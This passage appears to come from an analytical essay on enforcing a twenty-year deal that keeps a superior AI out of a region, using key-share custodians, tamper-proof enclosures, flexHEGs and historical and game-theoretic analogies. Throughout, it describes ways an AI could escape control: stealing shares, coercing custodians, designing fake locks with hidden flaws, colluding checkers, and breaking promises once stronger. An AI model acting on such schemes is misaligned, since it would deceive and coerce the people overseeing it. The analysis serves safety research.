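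These enclosures turn some thefts into losses, which may save the deal if the AI is good at stealing shares. Suppose an enclosure halves the AI's chance of stealing each share, but false alarms raise the chance of losing a share from 10% to 15%. If the AI originally had a 10% chance of stealing each share, a − c falls slightly, from 0.983 to 0.972. If it had a 50% chance, a − c rises from 0.49 to 0.87, and the promise holds again.

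Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for such protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still judge that national governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They also think attackers have a greater advantage in hardware than in cryptography.

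| Design | What it prevents or detects | How an adversary might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Prevents one person from acting alone | Win over both people |
| Coded lock | Prevents use without the code | Dismantle the device, or exploit a careless code |
| Zero-knowledge inspection | Detects a substitute | Corrupt the reference, or hide other machines elsewhere |
| Seal or camera | Detects an intrusion afterwards | Copy the secret and leave before anyone looks |
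| Enclosure that erases its contents | Prevents extraction if the sensors notice | Find a method of attack that no sensor covers |

### Rules that an owner can't revoke

The most ambitious plan puts such enclosures around AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal a chip together with a second processor that monitors the chip's work and can block it. Petrie and colleagues suggest using these devices for binding commitments. An owner would adopt a rule for a fixed period, be unable to revoke it during that time, and use the devices to prove to others that the rule was in force.

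This could ease the problem of who goes first. Each side could bind some of its chips, wait for the other to do the same, and continue until both had bound them all. Each could also renew its commitment well before the old one expired, so that the other side would have some warning of a refusal.

A flexHEG rule couldn't keep mining machines out of the region, because it governs only computation on the sealed chips. But the AI could bind its chips to a rule that blocks any training run above a certain size. If it had no other chips, this would slow the AI's growth, which could otherwise raise c and G and lower V over the twenty years. Few other devices described so far would limit this growth, which is the source of the problem.

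The rule has to hold even if the owner later changes their mind, so the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can remove the second processor, not just leave evidence of tampering. A fixed term also requires a trustworthy clock, because an owner could otherwise end a twenty-year commitment early by giving the chip a false date. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), therefore puts the clock inside the tamper protection.

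A command to stop is unreliable because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore prefer permits that expire, so the chip stops unless someone renews its permit. Like other dead-man switches, this is vulnerable to forged renewals and missed signals.

In *flexHEG*, Davidad, who originated the idea, shares Omohundro's optimism about proving that software has no exploitable errors. He considers protection against physical attack less certain but probably achievable. Any region of space has a boundary, so designers can try to list every way of getting information or force across it and add a sensor or a source of noise for each. He divides the problem into six parts and says that not all of them are solved. The list is the weak point against a superior adversary, because the AI needs to find only one physical effect that the designers missed.

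Researchers also disagree about updates. Davidad wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain later rules, so that the people who set the rules can make credible promises too. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could do this, because somebody would have to define the forbidden rules in a formal language and get a permanent layer of software right the first time.

Even perfect devices bind only those who depend on them. Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unsealed ones, and an AI with its own factories could do the same. They find that an agreement between states could be stable if, among other conditions, breaking it gave the violator no more than a 75% chance of winning the resulting race. An AI that already leads by a wide margin might well have a higher chance than that.

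Published work on flexHEGs consists mostly of designs and tests of separate parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, August 2025) described tests of a self-destruct component on an older chip. The component destroyed the chip in some arrangements but not in others, and its developers left connecting it to tamper sensors for future work. In a LessWrong post by jonathan h, TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for engineers to design and prototype them.

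In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published the next month, calls for AI chips that protect a model even during a physical attack, but that doesn't show that anyone can make them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built flexHEG parts into their chips, sealed chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace the others in frontier AI development. Adding the parts to existing chips would be quicker, but the protection would probably be easier to defeat.

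### Diversity, paper and fresh shares

The obvious remedy for common-cause failures is to make the custodians as different as possible. One custodian could use an American chip, another a Chinese chip, and a third no chip at all. But one device is usually the best, so diversity means that some custodians use something worse.

Suppose the best device has a 3% chance of containing a flaw that would expose every copy. If all five custodians use it, c is at least 3%. Five unrelated devices that each have a 10% chance of failing are safer, because at least three fail only 0.86% of the time. But if each has a 20% chance of failing, at least three fail nearly 6% of the time, and the custodians would do better to share the best device. Even unrelated flaws may not fail independently against an AI that looks for all of them, as Kumar's single proof against two checkers showed.

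A key share written on paper has no software to attack, and its custodian can burn it in seconds. But paper doesn't protect the custodian from persuasion or force, and it can't erase itself if a burglar opens the safe. A fire may destroy it, and if the custodian dies unexpectedly, there may be nobody left who knows where it is.

A custodian could also live somewhere remote, with no network connection, or keep her role secret, so that the AI can't reach or find her to persuade her. But a custodian whom the AI can't reach may not hear about a breach either, and she will then hand over her share on schedule. If she relies on a messenger, the AI can target the messenger. One remedy is to make the custodians visit the region before they release anything, though an AI that controlled the roads and aircraft could decide what they saw.

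Replacing the shares every year, as Shamir's scheme allows, makes slow theft much harder. A 10% chance of stealing each share over twenty years is about 0.5% a year, so the AI's chance of stealing three matching shares in that time falls from 0.86% to about 0.003%.

However, each replacement requires the custodians to handle their shares and exchange secret numbers, at a time the AI may be able to predict. If every exchange had a 0.25% chance of exposing all the shares, twenty exchanges would have about a 4.9% chance of exposing them, far higher than if the custodians had left the shares alone. In this example, yearly replacement is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure stays below about 1 in 2,300 per exchange. The custodians could avoid most electronic attacks by meeting in person and using pencils and dice, but then all five would be in one room.

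### Replacing the custodians

Nobody can count on five custodians all surviving and staying in their posts for twenty years, because people die or lose interest, companies close, and batteries run down. Lost custodians have to be replaced, or the loss of their shares will eventually deprive an honest AI of its archive, but the AI can try to influence who the replacements are.

Suppose all five custodians are replaced once during the term, and the AI has a 30% chance of getting its candidate into each post. It would then have about a 16% chance of controlling at least three posts, without breaking into anything. The risk could be higher if the custodians elect their successors, because each one the AI wins over can vote for its next candidate. Choosing successors by lottery from a large group would reduce the AI's influence over individual appointments, but not its ability to persuade the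 new custodians afterwards.

Replacing devices becomes difficult once the AI dominates supply. Petrie and colleagues say that the production of enclosures would need monitoring that satisfies every party, and that inspectors could take apart a sample of components to check that they match the published design. This assumes that people still have their own factories, or can at least examine what the AI's factories produce. If the AI also makes the microscopes and runs the laboratories, passing an inspection is weak evidence that the components match the design.

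The custodians could buy spare equipment on the first day and store it. That would protect them from devices the AI tampered with later, but the spares would age, and they would contain any flaws people hadn't discovered by then. Paper, dice and steel safes are more durable because a small community can make or repair them without the AI's help.

A community that can make its own safes may still depend on the AI for food, medicine and transport. Without openly threatening anyone, the AI could delay a custodian's medicine, offer to resume deliveries in return for her share of the key, and approach the other custodians in the same way. Spreading the shares across five countries would give little protection if the same AI supplied all five.

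At present, AI systems also need people to build and repair their machines. Import AI (2026) links the arrival of AI that can sustain itself to progress in humanoid robots. Until then, an AI that broke its promise would risk losing more than the archive, since people could refuse to maintain its data centres. Once robots can do that work, people can no longer use this threat, and the custodians will need the AI's deliveries more than the AI needs theirs.

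## Whether a stronger AI would want to be bound, and whether humans could tell

An AI that no longer depends on people for repairs could outwait most custodians, but it still needs humans to sign the agreement. If they expect it to take the region as soon as it can, they will keep opposing its projects elsewhere, and the AI will lose a trade it wanted. Defenders of automated enforcement can therefore reply that a strong AI has its own reason to want people to believe its promise. It might leave the custodians alone, or even help people build the device that restrains it.

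This reply works only if the AI needs something from humans, still needs it after becoming stronger, and remains the same party that made the promise. Humans must also be able to tell a real restraint from a fake one, which is the hardest condition to meet.

### The right to be sued

Schelling's best-known idea is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of a game theory book he hadn't read.

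Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* points out that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because a company that could not be sued would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. The essay also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his captive, but fears she will go to the police. She can't convince him that she won't. Schelling suggests that she confess to a crime or, if she has none to confess, commit one in front of him. The kidnapper can then safely release her, because he can use the evidence against her if she talks. An AI that puts up the archive as a pledge gives humans a similar hold over it.

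Schelling was at least as interested in using commitments to gain an advantage in bargaining. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can arrange to forfeit a large sum to a third party if he pays more than $16,000, and the seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An AI that could bind itself could make threats in the same way, for example by irrevocably committing to flood the region unless the humans handed over the archive. A program that nobody can revoke would carry out an AI's threats as well as its promises, although people would want it to enforce only the promises.

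### Lenders and the English crown

For much of the seventeenth century, lending to the English crown was risky because nobody could force a king to repay. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of his debt. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* describes a long struggle in which Parliament repeatedly asserted its power over public money and the Crown tried to escape it. The revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament much more control over taxes and spending.

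In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to respecting property. They note that a rule the ruler can easily revise has very different effects from an identical rule he can't change. The restraint appears to have helped the government borrow, and its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. This money let it fight a long war with France, and earlier kings would have struggled to borrow as much.

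However, Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest lenders charged for risk stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates fluctuated with wars and political trouble. If an AI accepted a sound restraint today, people might likewise take longer than the twenty years of the deal to believe in it.

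The crown's position also differed from a superior AI's. William needed new loans year after year, and kings had not volunteered for the restraint. North and Weingast attribute the new institutions to the goals of the people who won in 1688, who had just removed a king and could threaten to remove another. The case is good evidence that a ruler can gain from restraint, but it doesn't show that a ruler whom nobody can remove would stay restrained.

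### When power is about to shift

One of Fearon's reasons for damaging conflict is that the parties can't commit to terms. This problem does the most harm when power is about to shift. A state that expects its neighbour to overtake it may attack now, even if both would prefer a settlement, because the neighbour can't commit to respecting the settlement once it is stronger.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with AIs whose goals partly conflict with ours, describes a hypothetical AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world. The AI offers not to try in return for a fifth of the future. Suppose the future is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90% within ten years.

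| | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 70 | 10 |
| They split the future 80/20 and keep to it | 80 | 20 |
| They agree to split it, but the AI attacks ten years later | 0 | 80 |

Both sides prefer the split to fighting now. But if humans expect the AI to attack later, they will fight today, and the AI will get 10 instead of 20. So when the AI signs the agreement, it would benefit from being bound in a way it could never undo.

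An AI that wants a deal with humans has a reason to accept a restraint at the start, but that wish gives it no reason to respect the restraint afterwards. Ten years later, the same AI would badly want to escape it. The humans sign because they believe the restraint will work, so a convincing fake would serve the AI just as well when they sign.

*Agenda* also describes a hypothetical AI that has a 99.9% chance of winning but offers humanity a thousandth of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. *Agenda* presents this bargain as a way to salvage something from a disaster. But if the humans disarm as their part of the bargain, they remove the risk that led the AI to offer it.

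### Zinc and the patient autocrat

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more hopeful, largely because its argument does not require the AI to promise anything. It models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. It buys if a government can punish theft and would lose more by tolerating the theft than by punishing it. The paper then removes the humans' advantages one at a time.

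Suppose no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People the AI has robbed can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can skim, taking some of the zinc each year but leaving enough that they stay.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it gets in each year after a robbery. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. Skimming for ever is worth T / (1 − w). Robbing people is worth S now, plus later takings worth ws / (1 − w). Skimming is at least as good when

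**w × (S − s) ≥ S − T**

When S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI skims if it values next year at least half as much as this one.

A single dominant AI faces the same inequality even if people have nowhere to go. If it takes everything, they have little reason to mine more zinc, so its later income falls to s. The economist Mancur Olson used this logic to explain why a settled ruler taxes his subjects instead of taking everything they have, as a passing bandit would. Thompson expects a dominant AI to behave like the settled ruler, because its wealth depends on what people keep producing.

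Such an AI might choose to limit itself. Suppose people who fear confiscation produce 100 a year, and the AI takes 60. If a firm 40% cap on the AI's share would encourage them to produce 200, the AI would get 80. Thompson lists a fixed tax schedule, due process and a hard cap as possible limits. In the model, the AI has a motive to adopt them, but the model doesn't cover how people would know that the AI couldn't lift the cap later.

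In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of future output doesn't restrain it. People can then limit production to what they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance for more. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If buying the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and spending its time elsewhere is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as waiting reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

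Most deals with a stronger party are dangerous because the weaker party performs first. Here the AI performs first, but this works only for things it can hand over up front. An AI can pay for a year's zinc in January, but it can't on the first day complete a twenty-year commitment to stay out of the region.

| Humans' position | What restrains the AI | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing | Punishing costs them less than the theft |
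| They can move to a rival AI | Lost production | Rivals take less and don't collude |
| They are trapped under one AI | Lower output after a robbery | The AI is patient and still gains from human work |
| The AI has one chance to take | People produce only for themselves | The AI can wait for delivery and can't force people to work |

The last arrangement also requires everyone to wait until the AI has paid before mining extra zinc. If some people mine it earlier, the AI can take that zinc and has less reason to pay anyone.

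Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But he counts heavy taxation and even slavery as avoiding catastrophe, and expects that under them a patient AI would keep its workers fed, healthy and educated if that raised their output. In his model, an AI that taxed a region's inhabitants would drive them out as soon as a mine there was worth more than their taxes.

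### How long the AI needs people

The zinc example depends heavily on the AI's need for human labour. After a robbery, an AI could run its own mines with the land and electricity it had taken. If that raises s from 20 to 50, the AI holds back only if it gives next year at least 80% as much weight as this year. If s reaches 60, as much as the AI would have earned from taxes, it won't hold back, however patient it is.

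Thompson expects an AI to keep needing people because of comparative advantage. Even if it is better than people at everything, it may gain by leaving mining to them and using its own computing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. This is a good argument while the AI's computing power and machinery are limited, but it can build more of both, and people need land, food and energy that it could use to do so. Farmers kept far fewer horses once a tractor cost less than the feed, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

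He also expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital mind has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But a 30% yearly chance of a rival displacing it would have the same effect as impatience, because w could then be no higher than 0.7. A patient AI is more willing to spend decades building machines that replace human workers.

Reputation could extend the AI's need for honesty beyond its need for human labour. Suppose other AIs refuse to trade with an AI that has cheated people, and let R be the value of the trades it would lose. The keeping condition becomes

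**(a − c) × V + R > G**

If the value of the archive drops from 100 to 50 and the other numbers stay the same, the pledge contributes only 45. The promise still holds if the AI would lose trades worth more than 15.

Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that R would be so large. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that concern for reputation didn't stop European powers from breaking treaties with Native Americans. And if superintelligent AIs can inspect one another's reasoning directly, they will have less use for a record of how each has treated people.

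### The AI that signs and the AI that performs

The AI may change so much during the deal that its early wishes are a poor guide to what it does later. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that developers could train a weak AI to talk like an honourable person, and that it might often act like one too. They don't expect this to last as the AI grows into a superintelligence, so the later system may break even a promise the weak AI made sincerely.

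The archive works only if the successor wants it, whether or not the successor feels any duty. Suppose developers replace or retrain the AI five times in twenty years, and each new version has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's interest in these records. The chance that the interest survives all five changes is about 59%. If it doesn't survive, the AI no longer cares about the archive, so V is zero even if all five custodians stay loyal.

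A pledge that almost any successor would want, such as money or computing power, is probably also one that a powerful AI can obtain elsewhere. The AI can't replace the archive, but it may lose interest in it. I don't know of a pledge that clearly avoids both problems.

An AI that expects a successor with different goals may want that successor restrained as much as people do, because the successor could also threaten it. Much of the hope for deals with early misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with their makers' goals, rests on this common interest. Such an AI has a motive to point out weaknesses in the custodians' plans while people can still correct them. It loses that motive if it expects its successor to share its goals and reward it for leaving a weakness in place.

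### Real locks and fake ones

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with a strong reason to make an honest deal. Its laboratory knows that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the laboratory's AI. Even if the AI can make a binding commitment and announces that it has done so, the laboratory can't tell whether the commitment will hold once the AI becomes a superintelligence, because the AI may be lying or mistaken about itself.

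They compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If nine in ten cars worked, buying one at random would make sense. But a salesman who sees that she can't tell the difference will show her a broken one, so those odds don't apply to her. Honest salesmen also lose the sale, because she has no reason to believe them.

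An AI might behave like a car salesman who is honest only with mechanics, keeping its word to anyone who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers and cheating everyone else. Whether humans could trust it would then depend on how well they can tell the difference.

The 80/20 split gives a rough idea of how good they would have to be. A real lock gives the AI 20. A fake lock gives it 80 if the humans believe in it, and 10 if they detect it and fight at once. Let r be the chance that they detect a fake. The AI does better with a real lock when

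**20 > 80 × (1 − r) + 10 × r**

so r has to exceed about 86%. Being suspicious of everything doesn't help much. If the humans also rejected half of all real locks, a real one would be worth only 15 to the AI on average, and r would have to exceed 93%.

This would be especially difficult for people if the AI had designed the lock, since Yudkowsky and Soares warn that it could have left itself a way around it. The AI would need only one hidden weakness, and inspectors would have to rule out every possible one, including kinds that no human has thought of. For example, an AI that understood materials better than any engineer might recommend an alloy for the custodians' safes that turns brittle after ten years, and all the safes would pass accurate tests on the first day.

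The AI could also offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have to know that the tools worked, which raises the same problem. An AI that is still fairly weak may be wrong about how it will think later, and a strong one can probably fool the people who use its tools.

An AI that wanted to be truly bound would benefit if humans got better at inspecting it, while one that planned to cheat would normally be worse off. An AI could therefore show good faith by funding inspection research that it doesn't direct, or by letting people keep an unchanging copy of it to study. These steps are worth asking for, though an AI that was confident of fooling every inspector would agree to them too.

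### Programs that read each other

Game theory shows what perfect inspection could achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells each face two years in prison. A suspect who informs on the other takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Informing is therefore better for each of them whatever the other does. If both inform, they each get three years, one more than if both had stayed silent.

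Now suppose each suspect sends a computer program to decide for him, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program stays silent if the other's code is identical to its own, and informs if it isn't. If both suspects send this program, both programs stay silent and each suspect gets two years. A suspect who switched to any other program would get at least three, because his opponent's program would inform on him. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

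That program is fragile, because a single extra comma in one copy would make both inform. In 2014, MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a more flexible one called FairBot. FairBot stays silent if and only if it can prove that the other program will stay silent. Two FairBots will both stay silent even if they are written in different programming languages.

It might seem that each FairBot would wait for the other to go first. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows why they don't. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true provided the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots stay silent":

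1. If the system could prove this, each FairBot would find a proof that the other stays silent.
2. Each would then stay silent, so the statement would be true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and stay silent.

FairBot also protects itself against a program that always informs, because it finds no proof that the program will stay silent and so informs too. A related program, PrudentBot, also informs on some programs that would have stayed silent whatever it did. People who accept an AI's promise that they can't check are in much the same position as those programs.

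To use FairBot's method, humans would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to predict how the resulting superintelligence will decide. Nobody can do this with today's AI systems, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training. The AI would also have to be understood by the humans, not just understand them, because an AI that could predict them perfectly while remaining opaque to them would know exactly which fake constraint they would accept.

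Humans must also be able to recognise an AI that will cheat, and actually refuse to deal with it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence looking back and judging that people would have released almost any AI, whether or not it was going to help them, so its honesty would have gained it nothing.

Two superintelligent AIs might solve the problem by supervising the construction of a third that both trusted, then giving it power gradually. Humans can borrow a modest part of this idea by having the AI hand over its pledge to a short program or to five custodians following a one-page rule. They can read the program or the rule, even though they can't read the AI's mind. They can then prove what will happen to the pledge, but not whether the AI will value it enough to stay out of the region.

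### Building without the AI's help

The objection to AI-designed safeguards doesn't apply to the simplest form of the archive deal, because people can set it up without the AI's help. They can generate a key with dice, write the shares on paper and check the arithmetic of Shamir's secret sharing by hand. The AI only has to accept the terms. Where people do need the AI's skill, they can limit it to work they can check without trusting it, such as proofs that a simple proof checker can verify.

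Humans can also pay other AIs to look for traps. If three AIs each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a fake lock, at least one will spot it about 94% of the time, which is above the 86% needed to make cheating a bad choice for the first AI. But if there is also a 10% chance that all three have the same blind spot, or have agreed to keep quiet, the figure drops to about 84%, and the first AI does better by cheating. Checkers from different developers would help, and so would a large reward for the first to expose a trap.

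Binding the AI while it is weak has a similar advantage, but the opportunity may be brief. While people firmly control an AI, they have little need to offer it anything in exchange for promises. If its abilities then increase suddenly, it may soon want more than they can offer. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, if anyone can build them, could give people more time by slowing the AI's growth.

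Even with a simple mechanism, the humans can't inspect V, how much the AI wants what they are holding. The AI has a motive to exaggerate V, since a higher V makes its promise more believable. *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box", in which trusted AI delegates for each side bargain in private and then have their memories wiped. That would let the AI discuss its real plans and alternatives without revealing them to the humans. But the humans' delegate would still need a way to check whether the AI's delegate was telling the truth about V.

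### Small steps and short deals

If people can't recognise long-term restraint in an AI, they can try to risk less in each transaction. According to *Agenda*, a record of honouring agreements gives the AI a real incentive to keep honouring them, as long as each transaction is worth less than the reputation it would lose by cheating.

Suppose an AI can earn 15 a year by keeping its word and trading with people, or gain 60 once by breaking its word and never trade with them again. Let p be the chance each year that the AI will still want to trade the next year. Ignoring any other discount for delay, the trade it can expect after this year is worth 15p / (1 − p). That exceeds 60 only if p is above 80%, so the arrangement fails if the AI has more than a one-in-five chance each year of outgrowing its need for people. Trading in smaller instalments, so that the AI could seize only 30 at once, would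 lower the required p to about 67%.

A known final date causes another problem. The AI has nothing to lose by cheating in the last year, so people won't trust it that year, which leaves it with nothing to lose in the year before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists often avoid this by making the end unpredictable. That works when the players are equally uncertain, but a superior AI may know well before people do that it no longer needs them.

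A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be honest or to be waiting for something worth stealing. Either kind would keep ten small promises, so the odds are still even after ten kept promises. Instalments limit what the AI can gain from each breach but don't show whether it is honest, so people should be wary of making each deal larger than the one before.

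People can avoid most of these problems by buying something the AI can finish delivering while they can still check it, such as evidence of its own misbehaviour. One copy can hand over that evidence in a single conversation, whereas a promise to stay out of the region has to bind every copy for twenty years. A developer could also buy a month of honest work from an AI it doesn't trust, use the results to train a replacement, and then stop relying on the original. The AI would want more money for making itself obsolete, but nobody would have to trust its promises about how it would behave after that month.

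A one-year version of the region deal might require the AI to remove its machines this year and show people where they have gone, in exchange for immediate access to part of the archive. This would be much easier to enforce than a twenty-year promise. But people would have to renegotiate every year with a stronger AI, which might eventually see no reason to renew.

### The word of particular people

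*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* concerns promises that humans make to AIs. In a comment on it, its author, Cleo Nardo, says that the more she has thought about it, the more she expects credibility to come mostly from particular people's tendency to keep promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. She reasons that human trustworthiness shows up throughout the text AIs train on, in ways that would be hard to fake. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, adds that an AI would have good reason to doubt that human courts would be impartial in a dispute between an AI and a human.

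Mechanisms could still support those people. A commenter called eggsyntax suggests putting the money in a smart contract with a fixed recipient, so that trusted people would decide only whether the AI has met the conditions and would not be tempted to keep the money. Their role would be close to that of the five custodians.

The discussion is also limited to fairly weak AIs. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that she had in mind something like "Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000". Stephen Fowler is sceptical even about the weaker systems. He thinks people are very unlikely to bargain successfully with adversaries that excel at manipulation, and he worries that researchers will start negotiating on their own.

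Nardo's point about character is hard to apply to an AI's promises. A person may have decades of public conduct behind her, and she will probably be recognisably the same person in twenty years. An AI has a short record, much of it from earlier, weaker versions, and its developers may have trained it to appear trustworthy. If character is the main source of credibility, a superior AI lacks that source, and its promises have to rely more on a mechanism than a human's would.

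Verification problems do carry over. Mikhail Samin points out that an AI can't easily tell whether a contract is real or part of an environment its developers faked. People who rely on an AI's sensors and satellites would have the same trouble telling whether the region was really empty. Nardo and David Manheim also discuss a deployment trade-off, in which an AI that moves freely on the internet can check human promises more easily but is harder for people to monitor. When each side makes a promise, each needs some ability to check on the other, so more assurance for one side may mean less for the other.

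The views about human credibility apply most directly to a, because an AI will judge its chance of being paid largely by the custodians' records. Choosing custodians famous for keeping their word would raise a, but the AI would then also know exactly whom it had to persuade.
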